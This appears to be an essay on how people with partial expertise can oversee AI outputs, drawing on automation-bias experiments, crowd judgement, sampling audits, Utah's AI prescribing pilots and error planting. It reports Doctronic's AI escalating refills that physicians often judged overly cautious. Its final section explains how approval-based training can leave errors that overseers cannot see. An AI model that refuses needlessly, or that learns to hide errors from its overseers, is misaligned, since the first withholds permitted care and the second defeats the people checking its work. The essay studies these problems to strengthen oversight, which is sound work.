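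Overseers could test themselves as Collins tests readers in his transcript of the argument with Barish. He interrupts it after Barish's strongest point and challenges readers to work out what to ask next. If they can't, he warns, they know less than his clear explanation has made them feel they do. After reading an AI's clear explanation, an overseer could try to think of the next objection and escalate if none comes to mind.

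### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine offers better evidence on partial training, because researchers have given wrong advice to doctors with different amounts of experience. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in them. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong for two of them. People had written all the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. About 28% of the radiologists got both cases with wrong advice right, and 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong.

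In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into the standard categories that guide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw suggestions presented as coming from an AI. These were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The most experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

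*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 trainee radiologists on written descriptions of breast scans. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was wrong half the time. Ten of the trainees were advanced, meaning they were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging.

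| | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Deferring is better if AI accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, other physicians | 75.3% | 37.8% | 60% |
| X-rays, radiologists | 90.5% | 50.4% | 84% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |
| Written cases, early trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% | 67% |
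| Written cases, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% | 91% |

The X-ray percentages are estimates based on the published results, and those for the written cases refer to choosing the right next step for the patient. The last column applies the deference baseline. If a group is right with probability q1 when the advice is correct and q0 when it is wrong, its accuracy falls below the AI's once the AI's accuracy exceeds

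q0 ÷ (1 − q1 + q0)

The inexperienced mammogram readers would therefore have done about as well by copying an AI that was right half the time. The thresholds are based on the assumption that people react the same way however accurate the AI is. People would probably trust a more accurate AI more, and so catch fewer of its errors.

More training helped in all three experiments, but it protected people fully only in the newest and smallest one. The wrong risk estimates in that experiment were off by at least 33 percentage points, so the advanced trainees might do worse with subtler errors. They had more years of training than the early trainees and, unlike them, had completed the placement, so the study can't show which of these protected them.

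The participants often had doubts they did not act on. Early trainees gave the AI's wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones, yet they frequently followed the wrong ones. Both groups in the X-ray experiment were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. An organisation could ask overseers how confident they are and send doubtful cases to a specialist. This would use overseers' knowledge even when they don't know enough to correct the answer.

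General distrust of AI was less useful. The radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but its supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of recent research, found that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow wrong AI advice. But self-confidence may also lead people to reject correct advice, so it is a risky qualification for an overseer.

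### Gaining from AI and catching its errors

Less experienced people often benefit most from good AI, but this doesn't mean they can oversee it. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and Rinner, 2020) reports a test in which 302 people, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees, diagnosed pictures of skin lesions before and after seeing an image classifier's probabilities. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced gained the most and changed 26% of their initial diagnoses, compared with 15% for the experts.

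The researchers then altered the probabilities so that the classifier favoured a wrong diagnosis. Among the 155 people in this comparison, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and every experience group was vulnerable. The least experienced tended to accept an AI diagnosis that contradicted their own even when they had felt confident.

Newer systems show the same pattern of gains as the old classifier in that experiment. In 2025, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reported that PanDerm, an AI system, raised 41 clinicians' accuracy from 69% to 80%. The least competent improved by 17% and the most competent by 6%. PanDerm alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did no better than they would have by always accepting its answer. In a 2026 study of stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI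 support raised the share of correct decisions by non-specialist physicians from 60.0% to 84.6%. Neither result shows what people did when the AI was wrong.

People who rely on AI can also diagnose disease too readily. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI assistance raised generalists' cancer detection rate from 64.6% to 92.5%, but they also mistook more harmless lesions for cancer. Expert dermatologists' detection rate rose by only about two percentage points, and they got no worse at recognising harmless lesions.

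A small amount of training can help if it addresses a specific weakness. Tschandl and Rinner's classifier used the skin around a lesion more than people did when identifying actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. Researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, and the students' accuracy on these growths rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. In the X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful when the disease was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss it. A non-specialist could learn to check those places too, although recognising what is there would still take practice.

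### Statistics and research method

The mock jurors described earlier rarely noticed confounds, but training in research methods seems to help people find them. In 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett reported that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' answers to statistical problems and problems about confounded variables, while training in chemistry did not. Some of the problems were about everyday events, so the skill seems to carry over to other subjects. This fits Wiechert's finding that people with doctorates respond more to sample size than laypeople do. Neither study shows how many flaws a trained person would catch in an AI's work.

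Some statistical checks require no knowledge of the subject. If 20 people each choose a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers applied this check to 71 psychology papers and reported in 2017 that about half contained at least one impossible average. Typing errors or missing answers may explain some of these. An overseer could run the same check on an AI's summary of a survey, but the check would miss invented numbers that were consistent with the sample size.

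Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well people with general reviewing skills find errors that can be spotted without outside knowledge. Twelve people with teaching experience scored science, mathematics and computing videos, then saw an AI's scores and rated how much they agreed with them. The researchers had changed 26 of the scores in the analysis by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers' ratings distinguished these from sound scores fairly well. For a randomly chosen pair of one changed score and one sound score, there was a 77% chance that the reviewers' ratings showed more agreement with the sound one.

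The reviewers had already scored the videos themselves, and the researchers told them that the AI could be wrong. Dong and colleagues also excluded planted errors that could be caught only with knowledge from outside the video. The result is encouraging for work where the reviewer has all the evidence, but it doesn't show how well teachers would catch errors in unfamiliar physics. It also doesn't show that teaching experience was necessary, because all the reviewers had it.

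### Experience with AI tools

Someone who knows how AI systems fail might know where to look for errors even without knowing the subject. Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. In their grading workshops, some participants preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI was prone to make rather than check every test.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had come across AI-fabricated citations several times reported checking citations more often than those who had come across none, with average ratings of 4.2 and 2.8 out of 5. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, but the connection could also run the other way, because students who check more citations will find more fabricated ones. The survey relied on self-reported habits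 and did not test whether students could find errors.

Checking citations also wouldn't catch the legal mistakes that worried John and colleagues most. They gave three AI systems 60 contract cases, ten of which concerned recent changes in the law, especially a 2018 amendment on when courts should order someone to carry out a contract. On those ten, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, while all three did better on basic contract questions. John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments biased the systems towards outdated rules. If so, a student could confirm that every case an AI cites is real and still give a client the wrong advice.

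The systems' stated confidence was little help. Across all 60 cases, Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 in 31.7%, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. A student who has learned to ask "Has this law changed recently?" has a better way to spot errors. Someone who knows AI systems but not law could learn to ask it too, though answering it may still take a lawyer.

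The available evidence suggests that experience with AI does not substitute for knowing the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programming skill helped people fix silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians who thought they knew more about AI made more accurate diagnoses. But all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it did not test whether they could catch errors. Radiologists also rated their AI knowledge higher than other physicians did, so their expertise in reading X-rays may explain the connection.

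### Knowing the particular case

People sometimes know facts about a case that an outside expert does not. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on sheep farms in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists relied on research into clay soils and expected the contamination to fall within weeks. But the peaty soil of the hills kept radioactive caesium available to the plants that the sheep ate, and some restrictions on the farms lasted until 2012.

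The sociologist Brian Wynne described how the scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might reduce their uptake of caesium. Farmers objected that sheep used to roaming the hills would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Collins and Evans say the farmers deserved a part in the decisions because of their contributory expertise in sheep farming. The scientists needed to understand sheep farming well enough to use what the farmers knew.

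An AI that plans a farm's grazing could make a similar mistake, and a farmer who knows nothing about AI or radiation might catch it. But the Cumbrian farmers are famous because they were right. Nobody counted how often farmers objected to sound advice, so their false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Ruling out one answer

The method in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates an AI's accuracy from the options that specialists rule out. Suppose each question asks which of K diseases a patient has, and each disease belongs to a different specialty. The organisers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the patient has the disease in that specialist's field. A "no" rules out one option, while a "yes" gives the right answer, which the organisers can use separately.

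Let A be the AI's accuracy and c the share of ruled-out options that match the AI's answer. As in the earlier example with four options, only wrong answers can produce a match. With K options, a wrong answer does so with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1), so c = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), which gives

A = 1 − (K − 1)c

With four options (K = 4) and matches in 10% of cases (c = 0.10), accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The paper's main formula, A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2), uses the share of cases without a match, q = 1 − c. Here q is 0.90, so accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2, which is also 70%.

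Choosing specialists at random prevents the bias that would arise if they picked the options easiest to reject. The method assumes that exactly one option is right, that specialties don't overlap and that specialists don't make mistakes. Their mistakes matter more as AI improves. Suppose there are four options and specialists reject the right answer 5% of the time when asked about it, but never accept a wrong one. An AI that was right 70% of the time would appear right about 67% of the time, and one that was right 97% of the time would appear right only 92% of the time.

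A rejection also carries less information than a right answer. If the AI is 70% accurate on questions with four options, the organisers need almost four times as many rejections as known answers to estimate its accuracy equally precisely. Even with 1,000 rejections, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 76%.

In one test, estimates based on 300 rejections per run put a small OpenAI model's accuracy on medical licensing questions at 92.67% on average, compared with 92.66% using the full answer key. On a broader set of questions, the estimates averaged 77.0%, compared with 78.0% using the answer key, but they had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across three runs. The researchers generated all the rejections from answer keys, so the tests confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real cardiologists can reliably rule out heart disease.

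To check a single answer, it would be better to ask the specialist whose field the answer belongs to. If the AI diagnoses heart disease and a cardiologist can reliably reject wrong diagnoses of heart disease, one question settles whether the answer is right. Asking a random specialist about one of four options would reveal only half the errors, because it works only if the question happens to be about the AI's answer or the right one. But random questions let the organisers reuse the replies to test any number of AI systems, and the specialists never see an AI's answer that might influence them.

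Engineers could use the same approach to find the source of a software fault, with each one checking the part they maintain. This combines narrow expertise with knowledge of the particular system. But if the fault lies in how two parts interact, every engineer could report that their own part works and the team would still not know the cause.

The table compares the kinds of partial knowledge. Referred expertise belongs with the neighbouring specialty.

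| Knowledge | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some training in the field | Advice that contradicts familiar signs | Wrong advice on difficult or unfamiliar cases | Good: several experiments with wrong advice, though few used real AI errors |
| A neighbouring specialty | Mistakes in knowledge the fields share | Traps that only specialists know | Moderate: one large X-ray experiment |
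| Fluency without practice | Missing steps, unanswered objections and discredited sources | Calculation errors and how much a gap matters | Weak: the tests measured passing as an expert |
| Statistics and research method | Confounds and impossible numbers | False facts and consistent invented data | Moderate for reasoning in general, weak for AI errors |
| Experience with AI tools | Fabricated citations and other known failures | New kinds of failure and errors that require subject knowledge | Weak: mostly self-reported habits |
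| Knowledge of the case | Wrong assumptions about a person, place or system | Mistakes in the general science | Weak: case studies without false-alarm rates |
| Knowledge that rules out one answer | Impossible answers within the specialist's field | Errors outside that field | Sound mathematics, but no test with real specialists |

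## Pooling lay judgements and sampling with experts

When no available overseer knows enough, an organisation can ask several people and combine their answers. It can also let non-experts or software handle most of the work and have experts check a small part of it.

### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Adding more judges raises the majority's accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second.

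Jury theorems favour crowds only in suitable circumstances, as Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* (2021). Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because people who never speak to each other can still share evidence or assumptions. Dietrich's *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who shared economic theories and had all seen the same apparently safe bank balance sheets.

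The table shows how often a majority is right. In the middle row, everyone relies on the same source for half the questions, and that source is also right 60% of the time.

| | 3 people | 11 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independent | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| Each right 60% of the time, one shared source for half the questions | 62% | 68% | 79% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent | 35% | 25% | 2% |

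With the shared source, accuracy can never exceed 80%, however many people vote.

Majority voting can also be the wrong way to combine overseers. The overseer in the first section caught 30% of errors and rejected 5% of right outputs. A majority of three such people, judging independently, would catch only 22% of errors, because each of them misses most errors. If one flag were enough to send an output to an expert, the three would catch 66% of errors and raise false alarms on 14% of right outputs. Among 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, an expert would then review about 194 and find 66 errors. Real overseers would gain less, because an error that one person misses is often hard for the others to see too.

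### Crowds that match fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested pooling on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 American laypeople each rated 20 articles after reading only the headlines and opening lines. The study then averaged the lay ratings within groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

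The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time, and their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When 22 laypeople also saw the publisher's web domain, their average rating correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average.

This comparison gives the crowd an advantage, because averaging the three fact-checkers' ratings cancels some of their individual errors. A rough calculation puts the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker at 0.57, slightly below the 0.62 between fact-checkers. That is still impressive for people who did no research, and ratings from ten of them cost only about 90 cents an article.

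When two articles were picked at random, one true and one not, a crowd of 26 people who saw the sources rated the true one higher 86% of the time. Crowds did better on articles on which the fact-checkers all agreed (90% to 92%) than on the rest (74% to 78%). Individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles, so crowds might do better or worse on other material.

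Laypeople can also judge some research. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate about 27 prominent findings that other researchers had tried to reproduce. Participants predicted the replication result correctly 59% of the time, or 67% when told how strong the original evidence was.

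### Why a crowd can be reliably wrong

Both tasks let laypeople use what they already know. Surprising findings were the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, so a general sense of how people behave was useful evidence. Political bias can mislead someone rating a headline, but some of it cancels out in a politically balanced group.

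Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* that the earlier success depended on experts turning studies into short descriptions that laypeople could follow, which takes time and money. An organisation that wants a crowd to judge an AI's technical report may likewise need an expert to summarise it in plain language first.

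Allen and colleagues warn that a crowd's performance depends on the statements it has to judge. Almost anyone can reject "the earth is a cube", but few people have any basis for deciding whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point. If everyone guesses, even a huge crowd will be right only half the time.

When lay judgements are pooled, a shared misconception is worse than ignorance, because a bigger crowd will more reliably choose the wrong answer. Suppose an AI correctly reports that a shoeprint match like the one described earlier identifies the burglar only about a third of the time. Many people would expect a figure closer to 99%, because examiners wrongly match only 1% of other shoes. If most of a crowd thinks so, it will vote to reject the AI's answer.

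In Carro's debate experiments, people who began with a false general belief chose the right statement 20% of the time before the debate. A majority of three such people, judging independently, would be right about 10% of the time. People who began with a false belief were also slightly more confident than those who began with a true one, so weighting votes by confidence would not have solved the problem.

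### What a random sample can show

A crowd cannot supply knowledge that none of its members has. If paying experts to check every output is too expensive, an organisation can send them the outputs that overseers or software have flagged, plus a random sample of the rest.

An expert who checks only the flagged outputs can't tell how many errors the overseer missed. In the first section's example, an expert reviews 75 flagged outputs and finds 30 errors. The expert would find the same 30 whether the other 925 outputs contained 70 errors or none, so the overseer's catch rate could be 30% or 100%. Suppose the expert also reviews 100 of those 925 at random and finds eight errors. The 925 then probably contain about 74 errors, though anything from roughly 35 to 140 is plausible. At $100 a review, even this imprecise estimate costs $10,000.

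A sample with no errors can also put an upper limit on an AI's error rate. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on the risk is 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence.

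Such samples often miss rare, severe errors, as does an overseer who waits for outcomes. If an AI makes a lethal mistake in 1 in 10,000 cases, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, experts would have to check 30,000 cases without finding a lethal mistake, at a cost of $3 million. If someone knows which cases are dangerous, experts could find more of these mistakes on the same budget by checking those cases more often, for example by reviewing every prescription for a high-risk drug.

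### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne in adults and prescribes skin treatments. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. Physicians check less of the AI's work as the pilot advances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

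| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation and side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the final sample as weekly instead of monthly. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

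Meeting these conditions establishes less than it might seem to. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of such events. With 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. Agreement on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions would be consistent with a long-run agreement rate as low as 89%. Physicians can also agree with a prescription that is wrong.

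The reviews also differ in timing and coverage. In the first stage, physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may have used the treatment for a week before anyone reviews the case. In the third, a wrong prescription that leads to no escalation or reported side effect could have a 90% chance of never being reviewed.

Limits on what the AI can do make this less risky. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it has to block or escalate cases involving minors, pregnancy and certain other conditions. The wrong acne cream will usually do little harm, but mistaking another disease for acne could do more, and a patient who trusts the diagnosis may not report anything. If someone reports a severe adverse event, the state requires an immediate return to full physician review.

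Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, shows why each type of case needs its own sample. The company could originally seek to move beyond full review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medications. If ten groups had shared the original 250 equally, each would have had only 25 reviewed. Even if physicians found no errors in those 25, the group's error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. With 250 error-free prescriptions, that limit falls to 1.2%. After full review ends, physicians check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

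In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they feared the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Officials at the Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This answered the board's concern about the first phase but not about later phases, in which most refills would go out without a physician's review.

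Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in early results, physicians found 97% of the AI's renewals appropriate. But a renewal counted as appropriate if either the first or the second reviewer approved it, so each renewal had two chances to pass.

### When to send a case to an expert

An overseer should escalate a case when the expected loss from an unnoticed error exceeds the cost of an expert's review. If P is the probability of an error, L the loss if nobody notices it and C the cost of the review, the rule is to escalate when

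P × L > C

This assumes that the expert always catches the error and can prevent the loss. If the expert would do so only 80% of the time, the left side should be multiplied by 0.8. C should include any harm from making the patient wait.

Suppose a physician's review of an acne prescription costs $30. The AI has a 4% chance of having chosen the wrong cream, a loss to the patient of $200 in money and discomfort, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of having overlooked a skin cancer, a loss of $500,000. The expected losses are $8 and $50, so the case should go to the physician, but it would not be worth reviewing for the $8 alone. The decision therefore depends on an error too rare to measure with a sample of a few hundred cases.

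Using the upper limit from a clean sample doesn't solve this. After 500 patients with no missed cancers, the limit is 0.6%, which would imply an expected loss of $3,000 a patient and justify almost any amount of checking. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can lead to bad decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. Here, that would include how often dermatologists find cancer in patients who seem to have acne.

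The rule also applies to an AI that decides when to escalate. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of prescriptions, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The company said it could tune the system to approve more. Suppose that, for every 100 escalations, the change avoided 31 needless reviews but also let through one case that needed a physician. At $30 a review, the 32 fewer reviews would save $960, so the change would be worthwhile only if the error in that one case cost less than that.

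No one person is likely to know all the numbers. The organisation knows what a review costs, and random audits can estimate how often common errors occur. It takes a dermatologist to estimate how often a cancer might be overlooked and how much harm that would cause. The patient knows best how much a scar would matter to them. A company has a reason to underestimate losses that fall on other people, although Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm.

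A non-expert overseer generally can't make these estimates while looking at a case. Experts can make them beforehand and turn them into rules anyone can apply, such as "escalate if the patient is pregnant". In Utah, companies can propose safety benchmarks, but regulators must approve them with advice from clinicians. Patients can also ask for a human at any time without giving a reason, which lets them escalate cases the rules miss.

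## Deference, lost skill and AI trained for approval

Tests, rival advisers and escalation rules rely on people who keep looking for errors and can recognise some of them. Similarly, a patient who may ask for a human at any time will do so only if something seems wrong. Long experience with a reliable AI can lead people to stop looking for errors and erode the skills they need to recognise them. Training an AI on people's approval can remove the errors they would have recognised and leave the ones they would miss.

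### Why people stop checking

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Some of this deference is reasonable. An overseer who has found no errors in 300 checked outputs can conclude, by the 3 ÷ n rule, that the error rate is probably below 1%, and may decide to spend the checking time on something else.

But that record includes only the errors the overseer could see. It would look the same if 5% of the outputs contained errors the overseer couldn't see. Once the overseer stops checking, the record will stay perfect even if an update makes the AI worse.

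Rare errors are harder to notice, even for people who keep looking. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

AI agents create a further problem by repeatedly asking for permission to continue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

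### A heart-sound AI that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI breaking down. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. They then edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

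Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They were less accurate than the AI while it was reliable and more accurate once it became less reliable, so they were overruling some of its mistakes. But after the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had reported in 2021 that techniques of this kind reduced overreliance on AI, but judging first did not help here. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The first judgements of the judge-first group had not become significantly less accurate, so after seeing the advice they must have changed right answers to wrong ones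 more often than the reverse. Their confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues caution that the AI declined faster than most real systems would, and that the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. They suggest that hospitals and developers look for malfunctions across many cases, because a physician treating one patient at a time cannot easily see them.

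An organisation could detect a fall in an AI's accuracy by recording how often overseers' first judgements differ from the AI's answers. Suppose a physician judges 80% of heart sounds correctly when working alone, and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The physician will disagree with the AI in 26% of cases if the AI is right 90% of the time, and in 44% if it is right 60% of the time. If the organisation knows the usual disagreement rate, about 50 cases give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%, even if no physician has noticed a problem and nobody knows which answers were right. With an overseer who is right only 60% of the time, the disagreement rates would be 42% and 48%, and the same chance of detection would require more than 500 cases.

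### Teachers and wrong grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one grade each. Every teacher saw a student's five answers, a list saying which were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI had. The table shows how far, on average, their revised grades were from the fair grade.

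| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label left their final grades 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the correct grade when the original grade was too harsh. The label made no significant difference when the original was too lenient, so the experiment doesn't show that teachers generally miss more of an AI's mistakes than of a colleague's. With either label, teachers corrected part of the three-point error and left a good deal of it.

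The label's effect on harsh grades was statistically significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain. No teacher saw a correct grade, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed one.

### What experts' failures imply for non-experts

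The teachers could have worked out the fair grade without knowing the subject, by counting the correct answers and doubling the number. A non-expert would probably feel the same pull towards the grade already on the page.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians also struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, but the physicians did not notice. According to DHInsights, the results were very similar to those of the team's earlier study with laypeople.

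AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better with the AI's best predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means they no longer distinguished the two, and a larger fall means they worried more about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were. The AI's mistakes included cases that nurses handled easily without it. Across the team's studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from the AI's mistakes.

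General training about AI may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six cases. Half of the physicians received AI advice with errors planted in three of the cases. According to AI-Rx, the training did not stop them from anchoring on confident advice. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

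Experts don't always defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their average performance. Telling every overseer to trust AI less would make this underweighting worse.

These failures are most discouraging for work like classifying heart sounds, where a layperson would have no judgement of their own to compare with the AI's. In the grading task, by contrast, a simple rule gave the answer. Where such a rule exists, an organisation could require overseers to apply it before they see the AI's answer, which would protect non-experts about as well as experts.

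### Planting errors to keep people alert

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that organisations plant known errors among an AI's outputs and measure how often reviewers catch them. Eighty errors are enough to measure a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, experts would have to check about 8,000 outputs to find 80 natural errors, whereas an expert could write 80 instead. The organisation has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss before anyone uses the outputs.

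Planting errors also makes errors less rare. Airport security systems do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In 2007, Wolfe's team found that people missed fewer targets after short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. But they missed fewer because they had become more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. An organisation should therefore measure the rates of both misses and false alarms before and after it starts planting errors.

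Planted errors have to resemble real ones. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, reviewers detected 29% of AI scores that were two points off on a five-point scale, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. An organisation that plants only glaring errors will therefore overestimate its overseers, and no organisation can plant an error that nobody has thought of.

Rotating overseers can help with fatigue. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a dial for rare double jumps of its pointer missed more of them after the first half hour. Shorter shifts make sense for overseers who approve one output after another, but a rested overseer still can't catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognize.

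People who audit an AI judge should also work without seeing its verdict, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends. Otherwise the auditors may show the same deference that the audit is supposed to measure.

### When training rewards approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. A second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict those judgements and scores the outputs during training. If the judges can't tell an answer with a hidden error from a correct one, training rewards both equally.

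Suppose 80 of an AI's 100 outputs are right, 10 are visibly wrong and 10 are invisibly wrong. Training then turns half the visible errors into right answers and the other half into invisible errors.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 85 |
| Visibly wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Invisibly wrong | 10 | 15 |
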